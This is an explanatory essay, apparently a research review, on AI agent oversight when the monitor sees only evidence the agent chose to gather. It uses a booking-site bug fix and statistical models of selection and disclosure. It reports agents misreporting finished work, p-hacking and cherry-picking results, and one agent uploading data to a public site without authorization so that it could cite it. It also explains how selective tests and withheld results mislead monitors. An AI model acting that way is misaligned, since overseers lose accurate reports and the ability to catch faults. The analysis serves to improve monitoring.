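# Oversight that relies on evidence the overseen agent chose to collect

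## How a monitor comes to depend on the agent it watches

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files or fetch web pages, and decides what to do next from each result. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how users who delegate long tasks stop making each decision themselves and oversee the agent instead. An agent's monitor is the person or model that oversees it and has to judge whether the finished work (or, in some set-ups, the next action) is acceptable.

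Most monitors can't observe the agent's environment directly. They read what the agent looked at, ran, fetched and reported. The agent has therefore chosen most of the evidence used to review it, much as a company under audit supplies most of the papers its auditor reads. This evidence can all be accurate and still leave the monitor badly informed.

### A bug fix from start to finish

Suppose a booking website shows some appointments an hour late after the clocks change in spring, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. One function in the program converts times. The program has three groups of tests, which cover time conversion, bookings, and reminder emails to customers. The reminder tests take forty minutes to run, while the others take a few seconds. Years ago, the programmer who wrote the reminder code noticed the extra hour and made the code subtract it, but nobody on the team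 remembers this. Once the agent fixes the conversion function, the reminders will give a time that is an hour too early.

The agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model, passes on its requests and usually writes the log. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the task as text. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, a request such as "list the files in this folder". The harness carries out the call, adds the tool's output to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model sends its final message. The sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs is called the trajectory.

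On the booking site the run might go like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What the trajectory gains | What stays outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for uses of the conversion function and opens two of the five files it finds | The names of five files, the text of two | The text of the other three, including the reminder code |
| 2 | Fetches a web page about the time-zone library | The address and the text of the page | Other pages, which might disagree |
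| 3 | Rewrites the conversion function | The edit | The effect on code that the agent has not opened |
| 4 | Writes a new test for the spring clock change and runs it with the conversion and booking tests | The command and a row of passes | The result that the reminder tests would have given |
| 5 | Reports: "I fixed the clock-change bug. The tests pass." | The report | Any mention of reminders |

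How much of this reaches the monitor depends on the set-up. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) says that in conventional code review, the reviewer gets the changed lines and the agent's own description of them. In this example, that means the new code and two sentences. A monitor that receives the full trajectory could also notice that the search turned up five files and that the agent opened only two. But a monitor that only reads cannot get the information in the right-hand column.

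The trajectory also lacks detail about the parts of the run it covers. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trajectory's smallest unit is a single action. When an agent runs a helper script, the trajectory records one command, but not the files the script read or the hosts it contacted.

### Four questions to ask of any piece of evidence

Four questions help in assessing each piece of evidence that reaches the monitor: who chose to look, who could change what was observed, who wrote the observation down, and who the text is addressed to. The same evidence can be sound in one of these respects and weak in another.

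On the booking site, the agent chose every observation, picking two of the five files and two of the three groups of tests. The selection rule is the procedure that decides which observations reach the monitor, and the monitor often does not know it. The agent may have run the tests that were quick, that seemed relevant to the function it changed, or that it expected to pass. The trajectory in the table is consistent with all three rules.

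The agent has to change the code, since that is its job, and with the same tools it can usually change the tests as well. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) lists this among the ways coding agents differ from compilers. Estes and colleagues therefore want reviewers to learn who wrote each check and whether the agent modified it between runs. The web page in step 2 is safer only if it is somebody else's documentation, which the agent cannot edit. Bühler and colleagues recount a case, from a series that OpenAI began disclosing in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine and uploaded them without authorization to a public text-sharing site so that its browser tool would have an address to cite. Anyone who followed the link would have found the right data at what looked like an outside source, although the agent had put them there. The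 provenance of evidence, meaning where it came from, who recorded it and who could have changed it, is a separate matter from whether the evidence is true.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the harness recorded the test results and that nothing else confirms its record. What the harness records matters too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) imagines a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor can establish that the call took place and very little else. In another of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the email that was sent, the auditor cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or a retry that got around the policy.

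The items also differ in their intended reader. A test program prints the same lines whoever reads them. The agent writes its report for the person or model that will accept or reject the work, so the report has the most room for emphasis and tact. The web page is supposed to be written for programmers, but it can also contain text that a model will read as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. A monitor that is itself a model may read that text too.

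### What stands behind "the tests pass"

A monitor may conclude that the tests pass from the agent's statement, from test output that the agent obtained, or from running the tests itself. People easily confuse these sources because the conclusion, "the tests pass," is worded the same way in each case.

The agent's statement alone is the weakest evidence that it has done a task. In a conversation reproduced in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent replied that it had reviewed everything, that all ten items were in place and that the feature worked from end to end. The developer's next message was an error report showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also distinguishes an agent's statement from the outcome. Its example is a flight-booking agent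 that may finish by announcing that the flight is booked, although the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

A false claim can be harder to catch when it accompanies real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to fix a program with missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist in time, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent looked again and found that its code discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. A reviewer who checked only that the new code existed would have missed the false claim.

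Test output in the trajectory is better evidence than this, since a test program wrote it, not the agent. But even if every line is genuine, the harness copied it faithfully, and nobody tampered with the tests, the monitor on the booking site has test results only for time conversion and bookings. The agent never ran the reminder tests, so the monitor would have seen the same lines if the reminders had been working perfectly. The passes are therefore not evidence for or against the reminders, although "the tests pass" sounds as if it covers them.

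A pass also means little unless the test reaches the code in question. Estes and colleagues note that a recorded pass leaves the reviewer to judge whether the test exercised the change. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) similarly warns, about its own measure of verification, that a successful test run does not establish that the tests expose the defect the agent was supposed to fix. Passes can also become outdated, because test output describes the program as it was when the tests ran. If the agent had tidied the conversion function after step 4, the output would still be accurate, but only for a version that no longer existed. The summary that Estes and colleagues propose covers the checks the agent ran after its last edit, which addresses outdated passes but not tests that never ran.

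A monitor can escape these limits by making its own observations, provided that it also chooses what to observe. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate ordinary desktop programs through the screen. A judge that sees only the recorded screenshots can verify only what they show, which may not include the contents of a saved file. The paper's system can also inspect the environment after the agent has finished. On the booking site, the equivalent is for the monitor to run the reminder tests. If it instead copies the command from step 4 and runs it in the folder that the agent left behind, it gets a fresh result, but from the same two groups of tests that the agent chose, one of which includes a test that the agent wrote.

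Even a good check by the monitor covers only what the monitor chose to check. As *Knowing When to Stop* observes, passing an outside test cannot establish what the agent verified during its own run. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that was told to find the invented references in a bibliography by looking the entries up in several scholarly databases. One database returned only loose matches for three suspicious entries, two web searches yielded no usable titles, and the script for Google Scholar would not run. The agent named the three entries anyway, because their identifiers looked odd and it had found no close match, and its answer passed all nine of the task's tests. The answer was correct, but a monitor would have been wrong to conclude from the passes that the agent had successfully carried out the prescribed lookups.

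### Why no bad intent is needed

The monitor faces the same gap whether or not the agent is dishonest. Suppose two agents are working on the booking site. One runs the quick tests, sees them pass, stops there and writes its report. The other infers from the file names that the reminders will probably break, so it avoids the reminder tests. If the second agent doesn't write down its reasoning, the two trajectories can match word for word, and so can the reports.

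The careless version seems to be common. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, examined how coding agents fail on long jobs and found that they typically stop once the public tests, or tests they wrote themselves, pass. An agent's own tests are an especially poor safeguard because it writes them from its reading of the specification. If it has misread the specification, the test contains the same mistake and the faulty code passes. In one run, an agent building a mail server had the official standard in its workspace but wrote a test that put one command's arguments in the wrong order, then changed the server to match the test. Nothing here suggests deceit, and a monitor looking at the output would have seen a pass.

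Intent does make a difference to the odds. An agent that stops early leaves gaps wherever the work was slow or dull, and many of those gaps will contain nothing wrong. An agent that hides a fault leaves its gap where the fault is. But the monitor has to make its decision before it knows which kind of agent it has, and for a single run the trajectory may not settle the matter. (How often agents misreport what they did is a question for measurement.)

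### Why monitors accept the dependence

One reason a monitor does not check everything itself is the length of the record. Bolin writes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message. When the text grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, so late in a long run the agent itself may be working from a condensed account of what it did. Sun and colleagues add that the evidence for any one decision is scattered across messages, tool outputs and intermediate files. Giving the reviewer the raw trajectory therefore helps little, and Estes and colleagues consider it often too long for practical use in a review.

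Checking also takes time, and reviewers do not get more of it as agents produce more. One practitioner quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* went from a few hundred lines of new code a week to between ten and twenty thousand after taking up coding agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming such a large change as a cost-benefit decision by the reviewer, and treats appeals to be more careful as irrelevant. That fits what Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, heard from 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They found agent-written code hard to review, and one shortcut was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

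The best reason to rely on the agent is that it usually knows where to look. By step 4 it has read the conversion function, traced some of its uses and consulted the documentation. A monitor that starts from nothing must repeat much of that work before it can choose a sensible test, or it may waste its effort. Wang and colleagues describe a task that required notes on every slide of a presentation. One slide without notes is enough to prove failure, but a verifier that did not know how to search asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and kept scrolling without reaching a verdict.

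So a sensible monitor takes some guidance from the agent, which works well as long as the agent has a sound sense of where to look. It gives the least protection when the monitor and the agent would skip the same checks to save time. If the agent left out the reminder tests because they take forty minutes, a busy monitor will be inclined to leave them out too, and customers will be the first to discover any fault in the reminders.

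## What a good result is worth when the agent chose which results to show

When the agent on the booking site reports a pass, the monitor has to decide how much more confident to be that the program works. Under Bayes' rule, the monitor multiplies the odds it gave the program of working before the evidence arrived by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the program works divided by its probability if the program is faulty.

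It is easy to put the wrong evidence into this calculation. A monitor that reads "the test passed" may use the probability that a passing run exists. But what it has observed is that the agent showed it a passing run, so the calculation should be:

odds after = odds before × P(agent shows this | sound) ÷ P(agent shows this | faulty)

Both probabilities depend on the program and on the agent's rule for choosing which results to show. The same line of genuine output can therefore be strong evidence from one agent and nearly worthless from another.

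### One pass out of ten attempts

Suppose one of the booking tests is flaky, meaning its result can vary between runs of the same code. It passes 95% of the time if the program is sound and 30% of the time if the program is faulty. The runs are independent, and the monitor starts by giving the program a 50% chance of being sound. If the monitor makes the agent run the test exactly once and report the result, a pass is about 3.2 times as likely from a sound program as from a faulty one (0.95/0.30), so a pass raises the probability that the program is sound to 76%.

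If the agent can instead run the test up to ten times and show just one pass, a sound program will almost always produce one. A faulty program fails all ten runs with probability 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, so it produces at least one pass about 97.2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.03, and the same pass raises the monitor's confidence that the program is sound to about 51%.

| Runs the agent may make | Sound program supplies a pass | Faulty program supplies a pass | Probability of soundness after one shown pass |
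|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 76% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 51% | 66% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 51% |

Most of the loss comes from the first few extra runs, whatever the agent's reason for making them.

The monitor would have learned more from the runs that the agent left out than it did from the pass. A failure is fourteen times as likely from a faulty program as from a sound one (0.70/0.05). If the agent reports that the test failed once and then passed, the monitor should multiply its odds that the program is sound by 3.2 and divide them by 14, which brings the probability of soundness down to 18%.

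The monitor usually doesn't know how many runs the agent made, but it can average over the selection rules it considers possible. If it thinks a single forced run and a free choice from ten are equally likely, one shown pass puts its estimate at about 61%. That estimate is only as good as the monitor's guess about the rule. If the monitor asks the agent how many runs it made, the answer is also evidence that the agent chose to provide.

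### Stopping when the result looks good

An agent can also influence the evidence by deciding when to stop collecting it. The same problem arises in medical trials, where researchers may be tempted to test the data as they come in and stop at the first significant result. When there is no effect, a significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, provided the researcher tests only once, at a sample size fixed beforehand.

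In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe asked how likely a researcher who keeps testing is to get a nominally significant result. For normally distributed data, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives a false-alarm rate of 19% after 10 looks at the data, 25% after 20, 32% after 50 and 37% after 100. The rate approaches 100% with unlimited looks. A researcher who fixes the number of looks in advance can compensate with a stricter threshold. McPherson calculated that, with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each look keeps the overall rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. But an agent working alone doesn't usually commit to a number of looks.

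A running likelihood ratio works much better when the agent is free to choose when to stop. By Ville's inequality, if a hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio against it has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the data keep coming. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains the result through betting. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis at odds that are fair if it is true, so the gambler's average wealth stays at one dollar. If the gambler plans to quit on reaching 20 dollars and has probability q of getting there, 20q can't exceed 1, so q is at most 1/20.

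In the booking site example, the hypothesis is that the program is faulty. Each pass multiplies the ratio against that hypothesis by 3.17, and each failure divides it by 14. For a faulty program the average factor is 0.3 × 3.17 + 0.7 × 1/14, which is 1, so the bet is fair. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) states the general requirement that, under the hypothesis, each factor must average no more than 1, given everything that came before. Three straight passes take the ratio past 20. If the program is faulty, the ratio has only about a 3% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the agent runs the test forever.

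According to *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024), the threshold remains valid even when the decision to stop uses information from outside the record. It also remains valid if the agent cuts the record off at a flattering moment, because Ville's bound applies to the highest value the ratio ever reaches.

It fails once the agent omits results from before the stopping point. If the agent drops every failure, each factor the monitor sees is 3.17, and the average is no longer 1. A faulty program will eventually pass three times, and has a 62% chance of doing so within ten runs. Discarding a bad start and beginning again causes a similar problem, since ten fresh starts raise the chance of a false alarm from about 3% to about 28%. So the monitor can let the agent stop at any time, but needs every result from the first run up to that point.

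### Choosing the test

A complete record still leaves the agent free to choose which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much an agent can gain from this freedom. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, initially puts the probability of guilt at 30%, and convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its full outcome truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

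With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation between these two. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the result points to guilt, the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants.

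The judge updates correctly here, but the investigation is no use to them. They reach the right verdict 70% of the time, which they could have done by acquitting everyone. Their beliefs are accurate on average, but the prosecutor has designed the investigation so that the errors are wrongful convictions.

A monitor is in the same position if it gives a patch a 30% chance of being sound and accepts patches once that chance reaches 50%. An agent that wants acceptance would do best with a set of tests that all sound patches and three in seven faulty ones pass. Few agents could design tests so exactly, but narrow, quick tests work in roughly this way. Sound programs pass them and so do many faulty ones, as with the tests that the booking agent ran.

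The monitor can raise its threshold for accepting a patch. Its average belief after seeing the evidence must equal its prior belief, so the acceptance rate can't exceed the prior divided by the threshold. With a prior of 30%, the limit is 60% at a threshold of 50%, and 33% at a threshold of 90%. The agent can reach 33% only with tests that let through about one faulty patch in twenty. The monitor could also choose some of the tests itself, for instance at random.

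### When selected evidence is better than random evidence

Selection doesn't always destroy information. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares showing an evaluator only the highest of several noisy measurements with showing one measurement taken at random. When the evaluator knows the selection rule, the highest can be more informative.

Suppose an agent measures the quality of a program ten times and reports the best score. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true quality. A monitor that knows about this bias can subtract it. The corrected score is then less noisy than a single random score, with a standard deviation only 0.59 times as large. With exponential noise, which produces large flukes more often, the standard deviation is instead 1.24 times that of a single score, so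 even a monitor that corrects for the bias perfectly gets a noisier estimate than a single random score would give.

Selection helps when very high flukes are so rare that the best of many tries lands at a predictable distance above the truth. It makes no difference when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for extreme values. The highest score becomes more informative if the noise has a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel, and less informative if the tail is thicker. For a single reported score, selection helps exactly when −log F is log-concave, where F(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x.

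All of this depends on the monitor knowing the rule the agent used to select its results. In a 2018 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues state the main result for selection that the evaluator anticipates, and treat uncertain and unanticipated selection as extensions. With normal noise, a monitor that mistakes the best of ten scores for a single ordinary score overestimates the program by 1.54 standard deviations on average. If it corrects for ten tries when the agent made a hundred, its estimate is still almost one standard deviation too high.

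In the flaky test example, the value of a shown pass depends on the rule for choosing which run to show. Showing the best of ten runs gives the monitor almost no information, since either kind of program can produce a pass. If the agent must instead show the worst of the ten, it can show a pass only when all ten runs passed, which happens 60% of the time with a sound program and about six times in a million with a faulty one. A shown pass then raises the monitor's confidence that the program is sound above 99.99%, and a shown failure lowers it to 29%. The monitor still sees only one result from ten runs, but the agent can no longer pick the most favorable one.

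### How research agents choose their findings

AI research agents plan studies, run them and write them up, so they have many chances to choose which results to show. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In machine learning, researchers set aside a test set to measure a finished model once. If they use it to choose among many models, the chosen model's test score will tend to be too high, for the same reason that the best score from ten runs is.

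Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five finished experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test ranking. Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82% to 31.5%, and in 49% of trials it now chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, which had the best test score. If the test score influences the choice, it is no longer a fair measure of the chosen model. This is true even if the reason is one a careful human might share, such as distrust of a model that did well in validation and badly on the test.

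Newer models also select which results to report. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated trials of an employment program that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding. A test fixed in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

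Nearly all of the excess significant results came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data, not from the statistical programs that the agents wrote. When the researchers ran Luna's programs for trials of this kind on fresh data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant.

These agents had a request for something compelling to satisfy, and the behavior varies with the task and the model. Given real data on minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling result, Luna favored its chosen analysis when the numbers looked good. Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks, and its choice showed no measurable dependence on the result. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.)

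An agent can also select results through its rule for what counts as success. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes two agents told to pick, from defensible approaches, the result closest to a hypothesis. In 5 of 20 runs, up from 1 of 20, one of them counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two estimates was significant, which gave the agent two chances at a positive result without loosening either test.

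*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), however, examined the raw model calls and all the code behind two agent-written papers and found no significant reward hacking, defined as deceiving the verifier into giving a high score to an unsupported result. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results, although 7 of 11 people asked had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Two case studies can't establish how common such restraint is, but they are evidence against assuming that every research agent inflates its findings.

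### Finding the selection afterwards

Discarded results are hard to detect from a finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether research projects contained one of four flaws, including selection after the fact. Half of the projects did. The model was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% when it also saw the logs and code.

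For selection after the fact, the model's accuracy rose from 53.5% with only the paper to 70.0% with logs and code as well. With only the paper, it flagged 32% of the affected projects and 25% of the clean ones, so a flag should move a reader from even odds that a project is affected to just 56%. With logs and code, it flagged 67% and 27%, so a flag should move the same reader to 71%, but the model still missed a third of the affected projects.

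Logs also have to be usable. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), auditing agents checked claims from three research systems against the systems' own records. One report gave a coverage figure of 58.7% when the true figure was 44.3%. Three of six auditors missed the error because the relevant summary didn't include the true figure and only pointed to another output that did.

Finding a reported number in the records is not enough to verify it either. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A checker that only tests whether the value exists somewhere in the files will accept almost all of them. Many systems also don't release the necessary records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, found that 83% released code but only 38% released random seeds or execution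 traces.

Because an agent is a program, a monitor can also measure the selection rule directly. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and rerun it on many random subsamples of the data. They record how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks at least as good as it did originally, and divide this by how often it picks the analysis overall. They then multiply the original p-value by this ratio to get the corrected p-value. This is another form of the rule from the start of this section, since the correction depends on how the result affects the chance that the agent shows it.

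When Luna studied immigration and support for welfare, it tried six outcomes and described its search as a breadth check, not a choice driven by results. In the replays, it was 2.42 times as likely to pick its reported analysis when the result looked that good, so correcting for this selection raised its p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. In the employment trials with no effect, the correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%.

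Agents sometimes try to correct their p-values themselves by counting the analyses they ran. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave 0.053. The agent's count is unreliable because it depends on what the agent happened to see in the data. On subsamples of the same data, Sol's counts ranged from 6 to 194. The count also leaves out analyses that the agent would have run and reported if the data had looked different.

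The replay method still requires some trust. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the agent describes its chosen analysis accurately and that its code does what it describes. They also need the agent to choose the same analysis often enough to measure, but for 19 of 99 analyses in the employment trials, no replay made the same choice. The correction also can't recover everything lost through selection. When the researchers gave the program a real effect, a test fixed in advance detected it 79% of the time. The corrected procedure detected an effect 50% of the time and used 240 extra runs of the agent for each finding.

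## What a monitor can infer from missing evidence

The agent on the booking site reported nothing about reminders. If the monitor knew that the agent had run the reminder tests, the omission would suggest that they failed, because an agent that wants its patch accepted has no reason to hide a passing result. Economists have shown that, under ideal conditions, a monitor can use this reasoning to recover everything the agent left out. Those conditions seldom all hold for an AI agent, and what the monitor can still infer depends on which of them fail.

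### Why silence can give the agent away

Suppose the agent has run the reminder tests, and the share that passed is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, each equally likely. The agent can show the monitor the real test output or withhold it, but can't forge it. The agent tries to get the monitor to rate the program as highly as possible.

If the monitor takes silence to mean an average result, it will assume 50%. An agent with 75% or 100% then does better by showing its output, so only results of 0%, 25% and 50% stay hidden. These average 25%, and a monitor that realizes this will lower its estimate to match. Now an agent with 50% gains by showing its output. The remaining hidden results average 12.5%, which gives an agent with 25% a reason to disclose as well. In the end, silence can only mean 0%, so the monitor knows the result whether or not the agent discloses it. Economists call this unraveling.

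In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version for a salesman who earns a commission and has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may conceal data or describe them vaguely, but every statement must be true. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

The buyer always reaches the estimate that the full data would support. The salesman could always report the data exactly, so any other report the salesman chooses must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as the exact data would. The buyer understands the salesman's strategy, so the buyer's estimates are right on average. Since they are never too low, they can't be too high either.

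A monitor should treat a vague statement like missing evidence and assume the worst that is consistent with the statement being true. If an agent reports that at least half of the reminder tests passed, the monitor should conclude that exactly half did.

### What the argument requires

The argument depends on several premises, and AI agents put pressure on all of them.

| Premise | On the booking site | If the premise fails |
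|---|---|---|
| The agent can withhold evidence but can't falsify it | The test output is genuine | The agent can replace a bad result with an invented good one |
| The monitor knows that the agent has the evidence | The monitor knows that the reminder tests ran | The missing result may not exist |
| Showing and reading the evidence cost nothing | The monitor has time for all the output | The agent has an innocent reason to leave things out |
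| The monitor knows what the agent wants | The agent wants the monitor to accept the patch | The monitor can't tell which result the agent would hide |
| The monitor is skeptical, and the agent expects it to be | The monitor treats a missing result as a failure | Agents with bad results gain by staying silent |

It is especially hard for a monitor to know what evidence the agent has. Milgrom observes that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A monitor that gets only the booking agent's final report can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never ran the reminder tests. A trajectory that recorded every action would settle this, even without the test output. If the monitor could see that the agent had run the tests and then left out the result, it could infer that they had failed.

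If the agent expects the monitor to treat any hidden result as a failure, its best way to avoid an unwelcome result is not to run the test. The unraveling argument applies only to evidence the agent already has, so a monitor that wants the reminders tested needs some way to make the agent run the tests.

What a monitor can infer also depends on how much evidence it has time to review. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose an agent has ten independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and shows its best three, which are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The monitor can conclude that the other seven are at most 0.80 and expect them to average 0.40. It can't recover the individual scores, but if it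 is skeptical it won't mistake the three it saw for typical ones.

### When the agent may have nothing to show

Silence is harder to interpret when some agents have no evidence. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) describes Ronald Dye's 1985 work on company accounts as among the first to drop the assumption that everyone knows the agent has evidence. Without that assumption, unraveling stops partway, and agents disclose evidence above some threshold and hide the rest.

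A simple case shows where the threshold falls. Suppose the program's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. With probability p, the agent has evidence that shows the quality exactly. Otherwise it has no evidence and cannot prove that it has none.

Call the monitor's estimate after silence t. An agent with evidence will show it if the quality is above t and hide it if the quality is below t. Silence therefore comes from two groups:

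- Agents without evidence make up a share 1 − p of all cases, and their programs have an average quality of 1/2.
- Agents that hide evidence make up a share p·t, and their programs have an average quality of t/2.

The monitor's estimate has to equal the average quality across both groups:

t = [(1 − p)·1/2 + p·t·t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·t]

Multiplying out gives p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

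| Probability that the agent has evidence | Threshold t | Share of all agents that stay silent | Share of silent agents that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even though the monitor reasons perfectly, it never sees evidence of quality below t. When 99% of agents have evidence, those with the worst 9% of results can still withhold them and look the same as the 1% that have none. The threshold falls slowly as evidence becomes more common. When p is close to 1, t is roughly the square root of the probability that the agent has no evidence, so halving t requires cutting that probability to about a quarter.

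At p = 0.9, the monitor rates every silent agent's program at 0.24, which is correct on average but wrong for both kinds of silent agent. The programs of agents without evidence average 0.50, and those of agents hiding evidence average 0.12. The monitor therefore rates the programs of honest agents that couldn't run a test at about half their actual average, and those of agents hiding evidence at twice theirs.

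The monitor is already as skeptical as the facts justify, so to learn more from missing evidence, it has to make an honest agent more likely to report that evidence. On the booking site, it could include the reminder tests in every job and give the agent forty minutes to run them. If the agent still showed no result, there would be few innocent explanations.

### Readers who trust silence too much

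People often don't reason this way. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument in a laboratory game where one player could disclose private information to another, whose decision affected them both. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so unraveling was incomplete. Many of the players making the decision were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

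How much the informed players withheld depended strongly on what they expected the other players to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Withholding bad news was therefore a sensible response to the other players' trust.

Suppose that in the model above, 90% of agents have evidence and a trusting monitor rates silent agents' programs at 0.50, as if silence carried no information. Agents then hide every result below 0.50, which raises the share of all agents that hide evidence from 22% to 45%. The monitor also overrates silent agents' programs, which average only about 0.30.

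Feedback can correct this error. If every agent has evidence and the monitor rates silence at 0.50, the hidden results average 0.25. If the monitor learns this and lowers its rating to 0.25, the next hidden results average 0.125, so each round of feedback halves the rating. But the monitor has to find out what the agent left out, and code review usually doesn't reveal that quickly. A reviewer who accepts the booking patch may not learn about the reminders until the clocks change.

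### Announcing a rule in advance

Hart and colleagues show that, under fairly natural conditions, a monitor gains nothing by promising in advance how it will treat each kind of evidence. An example of such a promise is leniency for agents that admit to bad results.

In one example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth, while the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have evidence that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth 30. Professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence keep quiet, so the dean pays every silent professor 50, the average value of those with bad evidence and those with none.

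To get professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to pay them more for revealing it than for staying silent. But the professors who revealed it would be worth 30 and the silent ones 60, so the dean would be paying more to the group that was worth less. The dean does better by paying both groups 50.

Hart and colleagues prove that this holds generally for what they call evidence games. Agents in these games can withhold evidence but can't falsify it, and they all want the highest possible reward, whatever their evidence shows. Hart and colleagues also assume that agents slightly prefer to tell the whole truth, so they reveal everything when they have nothing to gain by hiding it. Under these assumptions, a decision-maker who commits to a policy beforehand does exactly as well as one who waits to see the evidence.

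A monitor should therefore not promise to ignore silence. If the dean promised to pay silent professors 60, as though none of them were hiding anything, the average squared error in pay would rise from 150 to 225. Hart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the right to remain silent in American law, under which a judge or jury may not hold a defendant's silence against them. They conclude that courts should allow inferences from silence.

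Promises do help when some agents don't want the highest reward. In another example, half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60. The other half have evidence that they are worth 30, but want a salary close to 50 because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without a promise, the dean pays everyone 45, so every salary is wrong by 15. If the dean instead promises 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, the professors with bad evidence will reveal it, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean then pays them correctly and overpays the others by 15, but must keep paying 75 to people now known to be worth 60. A monitor can't use this method on an AI agent that cares only about getting its work accepted.

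### Naming the evidence

The result about promises assumes the agent's evidence is fixed, but a coding agent can often produce more evidence if it knows what the monitor will ask for. Requiring the agent to submit the reminder results gives it a reason to run those tests, which raises p in the model of silence.

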